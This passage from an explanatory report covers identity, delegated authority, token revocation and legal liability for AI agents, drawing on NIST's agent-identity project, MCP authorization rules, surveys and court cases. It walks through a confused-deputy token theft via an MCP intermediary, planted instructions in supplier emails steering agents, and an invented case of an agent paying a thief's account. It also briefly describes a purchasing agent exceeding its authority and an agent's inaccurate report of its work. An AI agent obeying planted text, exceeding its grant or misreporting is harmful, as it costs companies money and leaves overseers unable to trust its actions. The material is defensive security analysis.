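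PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that shops, card issuers and card networks don't normally exchange details of what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework to give all three access to those details.

Shops may have to support several schemes for some time. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns them against waiting for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies are working to make their schemes compatible.

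Even a precise permission is of limited use if the shop can't tell whose it is. Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, wrote in September in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the unresolved question was who or what is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it.

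## NIST's project on agent identity: tracing an action to a person

Companies usually ask who was behind an agent's action after something has gone wrong. If a supplier complains about an email from Dana's account, her employer will want to know whether she or her AI assistant wrote it, and who asked for it. A project at NIST, a US government agency, is studying how far existing identity standards could be used to answer these questions.

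The project belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center builds example systems in its laboratories from commercial products and publishes guides that other organisations can follow.

### The concept paper and its 600 responses

The center set out its plan in February 2026 in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a short concept paper made up largely of questions. They cover how companies use agents, then identification, authentication, authorization, audit records and prompt injection. Booth and colleagues ask, for example, how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also ask who may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. A staff list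 and a table of average pay by team may each be harmless, but together they reveal the salary of anyone who is the only member of their team.

The paper proposes three uses to study: agents that help staff with everyday work such as calendars and documents, agents that analyse security data, and agents that develop and deploy software. Dana's assistant fits the first use, but the project excludes the supplier's agent that writes to her because it comes from an untrusted outside source. The project may later cover agents that individuals run for themselves. These limits make the project more manageable, but several of the attacks on agents began with a message from outside.

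Booth and colleagues name six standards they are considering.

| Standard | What it could do for agents |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and the draft 2.1 | Issue tokens that limit what an agent may do |
| OpenID Connect | Tell a service who has signed in |
| SPIFFE, with its software SPIRE | Give each running program a cryptographic identity |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove accounts across many systems |
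| Next Generation Access Control | Decide access from facts about the user and the data |
| Model Context Protocol | Connect agents to tools and data |

The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. The password manager company 1Password, which responded, argues in *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) that agent identity is a set of separate problems, including how to enrol an agent and how to authenticate it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, describing comments on a related NIST request, points out that websites built their bot detection to block automation, but now also need a way to recognise an agent that a real person has authorized.

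The NCCoE has published a summary of the responses on its resource hub. NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*, discusses problems that commenters and others in the industry raised. People share their passwords with agents, and developers give agents tokens that last too long and allow too much. Many agents run on an employee's computer under the employee's account, so they can do whatever the employee can. Companies also rely heavily on human approval, and NIST compares the result to an attack in which a thief sends sign-in requests until the victim accepts one.

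A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. But the project hasn't got far. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" and gives no closing date. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) Galluzzo's talk, scheduled for 10 November, still called the demonstration "planned". A company that needs to configure its agents this winter will have to do so without the practice guide.

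### One email, three log entries

Suppose Dana's invoice agent emails the printer at 9:14 to say that the company will pay on Friday. The mail service's record of that email depends on how the agent got its access. These entries are simplified.

```
Borrowed token:  09:14  account=dana           agent=none           mail to printer
Own account:     09:14  account=invoice-agent  agent=invoice-agent  mail to printer
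On behalf of:    09:14  account=dana           agent=invoice-agent  mail to printer
```

When an agent uses an employee's access token, its actions appear in the log as the employee's. The log often names the application too, but thousands of people may use the same application, and its name doesn't show whether the employee or a model wrote a message.

When the agent has its own account, the record clearly identifies the agent but no longer shows Dana. The agent also uses its own permissions no matter who is asking. If Tom, who can't open the invoices mailbox, asks the agent what the printer charged, the mail service will still let the agent look. This arrangement suits work that belongs to a whole team, as long as the agent's software checks what each person is allowed to ask for.

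When the agent acts under its own name on Dana's behalf, the log records both names. The company can also limit the agent to actions that both it and Dana are allowed to take. If Dana may read mail, send mail and approve payments, and the company lets the agent read mail, send mail and edit the calendar, the agent can only read and send mail for her.

{read, send, pay} ∩ {read, send, calendar} = {read, send}

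NIST favours giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (fixed strings that let a program use a service). When agents share a key, a log of its use can't show which agent acted, let alone who operates it.

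### How a token can name two parties

An agent can get a token that names both itself and the person it acts for through OAuth token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693. The agent exchanges the tokens it has for a new one that suits the next request.

1. Dana signs in and asks for the email to the printer. The agent's software now has one token that represents Dana and another that identifies the agent.
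2. The software sends both to the company's authorization server, which issues tokens. It requests a token for sending mail through the mail service.
3. The server checks both tokens and the company's rules. Dana's token may itself include the names of programs that can act for her.
4. The server issues a new, short-lived token.
5. The mail service checks the new token, sends the message and records both names.

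In plain words, the new token contains:

```
subject:   dana
actor:     invoice-agent
audience:  mail service
scope:     send mail
expires:   09:19
```

The subject is the person whose authority the agent is using, and the actor is the program using it. RFC 8693 also allows an exchange that leaves out the actor, called impersonation. The mail service then can't distinguish the agent from Dana, so a company can adopt token exchange and still have logs that attribute all the agent's actions to her. Even when the token identifies the actor, the mail service must record it, which an older service may not do.

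Even with both names, the entry would be the same if a planted line in a supplier's email had caused the message.

### Why MCP ties a token to one service

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to tools. A company or vendor runs an MCP server for a tool, such as a mail or accounting system, and any agent that supports the protocol can find and use what the server offers. Authorization is optional in MCP, but the specification sets strict rules, based on OAuth, for servers that use it.

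Under one rule, a server may accept only tokens issued for it. Suppose Dana's agent also uses a small translation service. If the mail server accepted any genuine token from the company's authorization server, whoever ran the translation service could use the token it received from Dana's agent to read her mail. The agent's software therefore has to name the intended server when it requests a token. The authorization server writes that name into the token as its audience, and every other server must reject the token.

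MCP also forbids a server from passing the agent's token on to another service. If the mail server in Dana's company needs to call Microsoft's mail system, it must get a separate token. If it forwarded the agent's token instead, Microsoft's system would have to accept tokens meant for another service, which would undo the audience check. Microsoft's log might also attribute the request to the wrong program. This rule requires more setup, because developers have to arrange a token for every step.

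These rules don't prevent every misuse of an intermediary. If many agent programs reach a mail provider through one MCP server with a single registration there, an attacker can turn that server into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority.

1. Dana connects her usual assistant through the intermediary. The mail provider asks for her consent and stores a cookie in her browser so that it doesn't have to ask again.
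2. An attacker registers a program with the intermediary, which accepts new programs automatically. The attacker gives a website of their own as the return address.
3. The attacker sends Dana a link that starts a connection for this program, and she clicks it.
4. The provider recognises the intermediary and the cookie, so it skips the consent screen.
5. The intermediary sends a one-time code to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now use Dana's mail through the intermediary.

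Dana had consented to the intermediary, and the provider could not detect that a different program was now behind the request. Under MCP's guidance, the intermediary should show its own consent screen for each program before it contacts the provider, and should require an exact match on the return address. Dana then has one more screen to read, and she still has to notice an unfamiliar name on it.

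An MCP server can also ask the user for more information partway through a task, a feature called elicitation. NIST warns that a server could use this feature to ask for a password, which would let the agent impersonate the user. MCP's guidance warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

### A chain of two agents

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. Suppose 40 suppliers haven't sent their invoices, and Dana asks a planning agent to follow up with them. The planning agent finds their contacts in the invoices mailbox, then has a mail agent write and send the messages. Dana's authority passes to the planning agent and then to the mail agent, which uses it to send the messages through the mail service.

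| Who holds the authority | May read | May write to | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Her own mail and the invoices mailbox | Anyone | She leaves or changes jobs |
| Planning agent | The invoices mailbox | The 40 suppliers | 17:00 |
| Mail agent | Nothing | The 40 suppliers, one message each | 11:00 |

The mail service checks that the last row permits each message. It gets no authority of its own from this chain. If planted text causes the mail agent to try to write to a stranger, the service blocks the message. The mail agent can't get the missing permission from the planning agent, because the planning agent doesn't have it either.

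authority passed on = authority the giver has ∩ authority the receiver requests

Otsuka and colleagues call this scope attenuation. An agent several steps down the chain can never gain permissions that Dana didn't give to the agent at the top. As a result, the mail agent will sometimes get stuck. If a supplier's address has changed, the mail agent can't look up the new one in the invoices mailbox and has to go back to the planning agent, which may have finished and shut down.

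Token exchange can record this chain but doesn't reduce the authority passed along it. The mail agent's token can name Dana as the subject, the mail agent as the current actor and the planning agent as an earlier one. Under RFC 8693, a service must base its access decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, and treat earlier actors only as history. The standard lets the authorization server decide how much authority the new token carries. A badly configured server could therefore issue the mail agent a normal-looking token with more authority than the planning agent had.

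Ordinary OAuth scopes also can't list the 40 suppliers in the last row of the table. NIST cites Rich Authorization Requests as a way to specify such details. It also cites Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, for passing the context of a request down a chain so that authority narrows at each step.

### Withdrawing the grant halfway

At 10:00, when the mail agent has written to 22 of the 40 suppliers, Dana learns that a colleague has already collected the invoices. She withdraws the planning agent's authority. The company then has to work out what depended on that authority.

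| Work at 10:00 | Whose authority it uses | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 22 messages already sent | Dana's | Keep the record, and perhaps send a correction |
| 18 messages not yet sent | Dana's | Stop |
| Reminders scheduled for Monday | Dana's | Cancel |
| Supplier contacts in the mail agent's memory | Dana's | Delete them or block their use |
| A message the same mail agent is writing for Tom | Tom's | Continue |

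Switching off the mail agent would solve the problem, but it would also stop Tom's message. To separate his work from Dana's, the software must record which grant each task came from. If all the work runs under one shared key, the company can't stop one person's tasks without stopping everyone's.

Stopping the 18 unsent messages may also be difficult. A mail service can usually check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so it may keep accepting a token after it has been withdrawn. RFC 8693 treats a token exchange as a one-time event, so cancelling the original token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens made from it. Companies have to add a way to cancel those tokens too.

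Suppose the mail agent sends a message every 30 seconds. The remaining 18 take nine minutes.

18 × 30 seconds = 9 minutes

If the agent's token lasts an hour and was issued when the agent started, at about 9:49, every supplier will have a message before the token expires. With a five-minute token that can't be renewed after access is withdrawn, at most about ten more messages go out. If the mail service checks every message with the authorization server, it blocks the next one. But then the company's agents can't send mail when that server is down, and each message takes slightly longer. A sensible company might use five-minute tokens for routine mail and check every payment individually.

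Withdrawing access is even harder once data has been copied. In a reply below NIST's post, a commenter from the software company Atsign argues that withdrawal must also cover data already delivered, and calls this "the part most designs skip". The commenter says Atsign's own product does this. A company can delete supplier contacts from an agent's memory if it controls the agent, but it can't delete them from an email a supplier has already read.

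### Agents whose owner has gone

When Dana leaves the company, whether her agents keep running depends on which of the same three arrangements they use. An agent with a borrowed token should stop once the company closes her account and cancels her grants. An agent acting on her behalf should also stop, because she no longer has any authority to delegate. An agent with its own account keeps running, and there may be nobody left who knows what it is for.

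*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes an invented case in which a team in a hurry gives a purchasing agent an existing account with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the agent has placed orders beyond its authority and changed suppliers' bank details, which the finance system approves automatically. The agent has no named sponsor, meaning a person responsible for it, so nobody is watching for such changes.

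Naming a sponsor helps only until that person leaves as well. If 15% of the 2,000 employees at Dana's company leave each year and each has three agents, the company has to find a new sponsor for 900 agents a year, or about 17 a week.

2,000 × 0.15 × 3 = 900

When the personnel department marks Dana as gone, the company's directory could use SCIM to disable her agents' accounts in every connected system. Disabling them immediately is safest, but may interrupt a job such as paying suppliers. The company could instead transfer the agents to Dana's manager for two weeks, then disable any the manager hasn't accepted. Busy managers may accept all of them without checking, so the acceptance form should at least show what each agent can reach and when it last did anything useful.

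An agent's supervisor can also be another agent. If a planning agent crashes, the mail agent it supervises may keep writing to suppliers unsupervised. NIST notes that companies often run short-lived agents but don't always give them equally short-lived credentials. One remedy is to let the mail agent's authority lapse unless the planning agent renews it every few minutes, but a brief network fault would then sometimes stop work that was going well.

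### What companies can buy today

Microsoft Entra Agent ID covers much of this for agents that a company registers with it. It extends the directory in which Dana's administrator approved ChatGPT. Agents get identities separate from those of employees and ordinary applications, and administrators can assign human sponsors to them. An agent can use its own permissions or act for a signed-in user, and administrators can review its sign-ins or block it. Microsoft also offers workflows for handing over an agent when its sponsor leaves. An employee who gives a password to an outside agent bypasses these controls, because the directory has no record of the agent.

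Otsuka and colleagues survey other vendors and find that each handles a different part of the problem. Saviynt's product manages human and machine accounts together, HashiCorp's Vault issues short-lived SPIFFE identities to running programs, and Vouched adapts banks' identity checks on new customers. No product covers everything from registering an agent to accounting for its behaviour, and the products use incompatible formats. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since added its own platform, which combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring.

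In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the federal government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing AI agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### What an audit record can prove

In its concept paper, NIST asks for logs that nobody can secretly alter and for non-repudiation, which means that a party can't credibly deny an action later. Software can make alterations detectable by storing in each log entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one. Someone who changed an entry would then have to change every later entry to hide it, and the log would still differ from a copy kept elsewhere.

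This protects an entry after the software writes it but doesn't make the entry true. The mail service's record of what it sent is safer to rely on than the agent's report of what it did, which can be wrong, as Ash's was about the deleted secret. NIST also asks how agents could log their intent. A model can produce a reason for each action, which may help an investigator, but the reason is only more text from the same model, and a planted instruction can shape it as well as the action.

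The name "invoice-agent" may also be too vague. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a recent IETF meeting in San Francisco where participants discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. If 300 copies of the invoice agent are running and one has picked up a planted instruction, the company needs to know which one. Otsuka and colleagues separate four kinds of identity that a record might include: the model, the agent's configuration, the running copy, and the authority delegated to it. SPIFFE can establish which copy is running but cannot guarantee what that copy will do next.

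More detailed records also reveal more about people. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer knowing. A log of that instruction would reveal much more than a log of visits to airline websites. If every service receives the same identifier for the traveller, the services could also combine their records.

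Flanagan points out that a service can often confirm that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. Dana's company could give each outside service a different code for her and keep the list that connects the codes to her name. A supplier that received a bad message could then report the code, and the company could trace it to Dana. The supplier would have to trust the company to investigate honestly, even when the company is at fault.

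### Extending the old standards or starting again

NIST considers most of these problems old and existing standards the foundation for solving them. Its guidance on protecting tokens, which applies to both people and programs, became final in September (NIST, 2026). An employer can do a lot with what already exists, and probably should before buying anything new.

Otsuka and colleagues disagree, arguing that engineers can't adapt identity systems built for humans and must design new ones for agents from first principles. Unlike a person, an agent has no stable body or legal standing. Anyone with its model and configuration can copy it, and the same input can produce different behaviour. The researchers also say that OAuth works well for one handover of authority but not for a series of them, and that some older sign-in standards were designed for a person using a browser. South's *Identity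 Management for Agentic AI* also lists agents that keep working while the user is away, and agents that delegate to other agents, among the cases that need stronger authorization.

Their claim that existing identity systems "have collapsed" is too strong, since they themselves judge that SPIFFE is ready for use and that OAuth meets some of the needs. They also argue that agents behave unpredictably, but identity has never shown what people will do either. A staff badge shows that Dana works for the company and which doors she may open, but not what she will do in the room. One reader of NIST's post similarly complains that permissions control an agent's reach "but not what the agent does with the permission". This is a good reason to add rules like CaMeL's, but a weak one for replacing OAuth.

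The objection about a series of handovers is much stronger, especially between companies. Inside Dana's company, one authorization server can issue every token in the chain, make sure that authority shrinks with each handover, and cancel the whole chain when she withdraws her grant. If the mail agent belongs to a supplier, the supplier's server issues some of the tokens, and Dana's company has to trust the supplier's rules, staff and protection of its keys. Another commenter argues that every organisation that joins the chain adds more of these dependencies, and that companies need a new design to verify them. The commenter is from Hushmesh, a security company that is developing such a design.

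Engineers are trying to extend the standards to these cases through Transaction Tokens and an IETF group working on identities for programs that run across several systems. Flanagan expects that deciding when to use such mechanisms and what information to send through them will be at least as hard as building them. NIST's project won't soon settle whether the old standards can be extended this far, because it starts with agents inside a single enterprise, where extending them is most likely to work.

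## Who answers for what an agent does: companies, regulators and courts

A log entry that lists both Dana and her agent shows who was involved in a payment, but not who should cover the loss if the money went to the wrong account. Within the company, that depends on who the company put in charge of each decision, while disputes with outside parties depend on contracts and on law that mostly predates AI agents.

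### What companies report about their own agents

Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 70% said AI could now decide and act in cases where a person would have had to approve a year earlier. 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

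If everyone answered both questions, at least 21% of these organisations have dropped an approval requirement and also can't audit everything their agents do.

70% − 49% = 21%

Illumio, which sells software that restricts which systems can connect to each other, probably sponsored the survey. Its vice-president of industry strategy, Raghu Nandakumara, comments on the results in Zorz's article, and some of those results suit Illumio's business. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named explicit limits on an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Nandakumara thinks companies avoid such limits for fear of disrupting a useful agent. He says they plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes".

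Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) found less confidence among 306 CISOs and other security executives. Fewer than half agreed that they knew where their agents were (47%), what the agents could connect to (46%) and what the agents could do (45%), and fewer than 30% agreed strongly with each statement. Okta describes the 45% as the share who can authorize individual tool calls, which is a stronger claim than knowing what an agent can do.

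Okta sells identity and access software, and its report recommends the company's own product for agents. The report's national figures also come from small samples. Only 14.1% of the respondents, about 43 executives, were in the United States, so the finding that 12% of US security chiefs feel fully aligned with their boards on AI risk represents about five people.

Executives outside security may be more optimistic. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports that 90% of executives in a separate survey of 292 senior executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools, while 52% of employees admitted using such tools without approval. Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents, reports that 94% of enterprises trust that their agents don't have too much access, but only 33% enforce this.

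All of these companies profit from worried customers. But the respondents had little reason to make their own employers look worse than they were, so their admissions of weak auditing are probably more reliable than their claims of visibility.

### The manager, the CISO, the employee or the vendor

Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved an agent's use should be accountable for the outcome. That manager knows what the work is worth and benefits when it goes well, so is best placed to decide whether faster payments justify some risk of a wrong one. But a finance manager may not realise that an agent is much more dangerous when it can both read strangers' mail and pay bills. In Okta's survey, 20% of organisations left agents to the team that deployed them, on an ad hoc basis, and those teams may lack the expertise for that responsibility.

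The CISO has the expertise and can usually see connections across the whole company. Nandakumara makes the CISO responsible for what an agent can access, what it may do and how quickly someone can stop it. He thinks it is a mistake to make security staff answer for business decisions too, which he says happens when nobody else is named. A CISO can enforce a $25,000 payment limit but isn't the right person to judge whether the company should spend $25,000 on printing. Only 31% of the executives in Okta's survey felt fully aligned with their leadership on acceptable AI risk, so many CISOs would be answering for a level of risk they hadn't agreed to.

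Some CISOs care more about setting an agent's limits early than about who sets them. Tarre (2026), in *AI agents need tighter access controls, say leaders*, quotes Noam Vander, the CISO of the IT software company Atera: "Nobody should need to approve every single AI action." Vander adds that someone should have decided in advance what the agent may access, which actions need approval and where it logs its activity. The company still needs to name that person beforehand, or it will end up deciding who was responsible after a loss.

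Dana, the employee whose account the agent used, is the easiest person to find because the log contains her name. She also chose the task and may have approved the payment. It is fair to hold her responsible for an instruction she gave or a clear warning she ignored, but less fair if she was asleep at the time, or if her employer switched the agent on by default and gave her forty approval requests a day. One person quoted in Okta's report complained that AI tools seem "designed to make you want to overshare them".

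Nandakumara says regulators and courts agree that a company remains accountable when it deploys an agent, so "the vendor is never the answer". That is a good rule for a company dealing with its own customers, but "never" is too strong. Only Microsoft could repair the EchoLeak flaw, for example, and it would be odd to hold a customer's finance manager solely responsible for it when Microsoft knew about it and the customer didn't.

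People who work with agents don't seem satisfied with who is currently held accountable for them. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Now Touch Twice the Data Anyone Approved* (2026) cites a 1Password survey of 1,000 security and engineering professionals at large US firms. Asked who should be accountable when an agent causes harm, 65% chose someone other than the person who currently is, and 5% chose the agent itself. Holding an agent accountable is hard in practice because it can't pay damages or be fired.

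These positions conflict less if a company assigns responsibility for individual decisions instead of whole incidents. The manager can answer for the decision to use an agent and for the limits on its work, the CISO for enforcing those limits, and the employee for what she asked and approved. The vendor can answer for whether the product works as promised. But each of them can then blame another, so the company also needs one person, most sensibly the manager, who must explain the loss and get it put right.

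### Moffatt v. Air Canada and California's AB 316

A company usually can't avoid a customer's claim by blaming its software. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided such a claim in February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

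The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected this. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

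The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Its reasoning applies readily to an agent that writes to customers in a company's name. It is less helpful when a criminal has deceived the agent, because Air Canada's chatbot gave the wrong answer without anyone interfering.

California has written a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

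AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but a claimant still has to prove negligence or some other legal wrong. The statute covers developers as well as users, so a vendor can't use that defense either.

### Amazon v. Perplexity: the customer agreed and the shop objected

Dana's permission may not be enough if her agent uses a service that restricts agents. Amazon has been in court with Perplexity over this issue since November 2025. Perplexity is an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an optional assistant that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. According to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site. Amazon alleged that Comet's assistant did neither.

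Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. For its CFAA claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. She relied on an earlier case against Power Ventures, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Power Ventures had sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop. By the reasoning in that case, Perplexity needed permission from Amazon as well as from the customer.

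The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August. Its opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), reasons as follows:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which means a person or a company. The assistant is a tool, so it can't be the party that accesses Amazon.
2. Access means entering the computer system itself. Comet runs on the customer's computer, and only the browser there contacts Amazon's servers. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.
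3. On these facts, the customer accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and Perplexity doesn't.
4. Courts must resolve real doubts about the CFAA in the defendant's favour, because it is mainly a criminal law. Amazon's reading could also have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for using the assistant.

The court did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the platform objects, because that is a question about authorization and Amazon's case had already failed on access. Smith also left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under other kinds of law, such as negligence, and whether different facts about its control of the assistant would change the result. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

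The opinion may give less protection to agents that don't run on the customer's own computer. Muse runs on Meta's servers, and SpaceXAI's bots use a cloud computer, so a machine that isn't the customer's may contact the website directly. A court could find that the vendor itself accesses the site, and it would then have to decide whether the customer's consent was enough.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the decision may give AI developers some protection. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are in the best position to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). This argument has some merit, since a customer's consent doesn't show whether the agent is safe. But a shop that also sells its own AI products may have other reasons to keep competitors out. On 10 September the court left its ruling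 in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Amazon then turned from hacking law to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, the facts behind the August ruling may change. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, with a notice that an unauthorized agent's access violated terms "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, though Meta says the agent can't see them.

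A contract claim can be easier to bring against the customer, who accepted the site's terms, than against the agent's maker. *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that Amazon at first suspended customers' accounts and then changed course. It suggests that acting against users may be the more appropriate remedy, because the law normally holds people liable for what their agents do. Dana's employer could lose its account with an online supplier even though she consented and the agent did exactly what she asked. To avoid this, someone has to read each site's terms before an agent uses the site, and the company may have to keep ordering from some sites by hand.

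### Named managers at banks and insurers

Financial firms have to decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Nandakumara says the UK's senior managers regime and APRA, Australia's regulator of banks and insurers, both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. The rules mostly assign responsibility by business area, and whoever runs an area is also responsible for the AI it uses.

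Under the UK regime, senior managers at banks and insurers have written statements of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager in charge of that area, but it must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The Financial Conduct Authority's *AI Update* of April 2024 explains that this regime is relevant to firms' use of AI. In its statement SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority also expects the banks covered by the statement to put a senior manager in overall charge of managing the risks of their models, including AI models.

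Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. The prudential regulator, APRA, runs it jointly with the markets regulator. Each accountable person must act with care and take reasonable steps to prevent certain serious failures, and can lose deferred pay for failing to. APRA's standard CPS 230, in force since July 2025, makes the board ultimately accountable for overseeing operational risk, including risk from outside suppliers. A bank that buys an agent therefore can't pass that accountability to the vendor.

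A manager needs evidence of reasonable steps, such as records of who approved the agent, what limits it had and how the firm tested it, but doesn't have to guarantee that the agent never makes a mistake. This requirement encourages firms to make decisions early, but it may also encourage managers to collect paperwork that protects them without making the agent any safer. These rules don't apply to an ordinary company like Dana's, though it could copy the practice of writing down who is responsible for what.

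### An invented case: the wrong supplier gets $18,400

Suppose Dana's company owes a printing firm $18,400. Dana set up an agent that reads the invoices mailbox and pays bills of up to $25,000, and Ruth, the finance manager, approved it. An email that appears to come from the printing firm contains an invoice with a new account number. The account belongs to a different supplier, which a thief controls. The agent pays the invoice. Two weeks later, the printing firm asks for its money.

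The company will normally still owe the printer. If it can't recover the first payment, the job will have cost twice as much.

2 × $18,400 = $36,800

To find out who should share that loss, the company needs records from several organisations.

| Record | What it can show | Who may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The original email and its routing details | Whether it came from the printer's real mailbox | The printer, if it let a thief take over the mailbox |
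| The agent's approved uses and limits | Whether it could pay a new account without a phone call to the supplier | Ruth, if she allowed this |
| The settings in force that day | Whether the software enforced Ruth's limits | The CISO, if it didn't |
| The approval request as Dana saw it | Whether it showed that the account number was new | Dana, if it was clear and she agreed |
| The vendor's contract and logs | Whether the product did what the vendor promised | The vendor, if it didn't |
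| The instruction the bank received | Whether the bank made the security checks it had agreed to make | The bank, if it didn't |

Many companies couldn't assemble these records quickly. Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling and recording access to data, surveyed 459 people and found that only 27% of their organisations could produce a complete AI audit record within one business day. About half couldn't produce one at all. A delay can be expensive, because a bank is most likely to recover a transfer before the thief moves the money on.

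In the United States, a claim against the bank would depend largely on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which states have adopted to govern business transfers. A payment counts as authorized if the customer authorized it or is bound by it under the law of agency, which determines when one person's acts bind another. The company connected the AI agent and gave it the power to pay, so the bank has a strong argument that the payment was authorized.

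The answer is less certain if Ruth had told the agent's software to hold payments to new accounts and it paid anyway. The bank would never have received that instruction. A human employee who exceeds private instructions can often still bind an employer, because outsiders reasonably rely on the employee's apparent authority. Judges developed that rule for people, and how far it applies to software is unsettled. If a court treated the finance agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Comet's assistant, it might regard the payment as the company's own act, even though it went against Ruth's instruction. Signed payment records like those in Google's and Mastercard's schemes would help prove what the company had authorized, but they wouldn't settle how to divide the loss.

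The company has a better argument against the printer if the thief used the printer's real mailbox. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a US appeals court considered a similar fraud that didn't involve AI, in which a car dealer sent payment for 20 vehicles to a hacker using the seller's email account. The court sent the case back for a trial on whether either dealer had been careless. If both had, a judge could split the loss between them. If a court took that approach here and put 40% of the fault on the printer, the company would owe the printer 60% of the bill.

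0.6 × $18,400 = $11,040

It is unclear what a court would expect of a careful company that uses an agent. A clerk who paid a new account without first phoning the supplier would probably look careless. If an agent did the same, the company might argue that its agent made fewer mistakes than its clerks. The supplier could answer that the danger of letting an agent read strangers' mail and pay bills was well known by 2026.

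A claim against the vendor may be worth little even if the product was at fault, because software contracts often limit what a vendor has to pay. If the agent cost $1,200 a year and the contract limited damages to one year's fees, the company would recover at most $1,200 of its $18,400. In California, AB 316 would stop the vendor from arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The vendor could still argue that Ruth gave the agent too much authority, and it could probably rely on the contract's limit.

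Courts also haven't settled whether a vendor must protect customers from an attack it knows it can't always block. Microsoft tells customers that it doesn't expect to stop every prompt injection. That warning might help a vendor by showing that the customer accepted the risk, or hurt it by showing that the vendor foresaw the harm. Before it connects the agent, Dana's company could avoid some of this uncertainty by asking for a higher limit on damages and a right to see the vendor's logs. The vendor may charge more for those terms or refuse them, and Ruth would then have to decide whether the agent is still worth using for payments.
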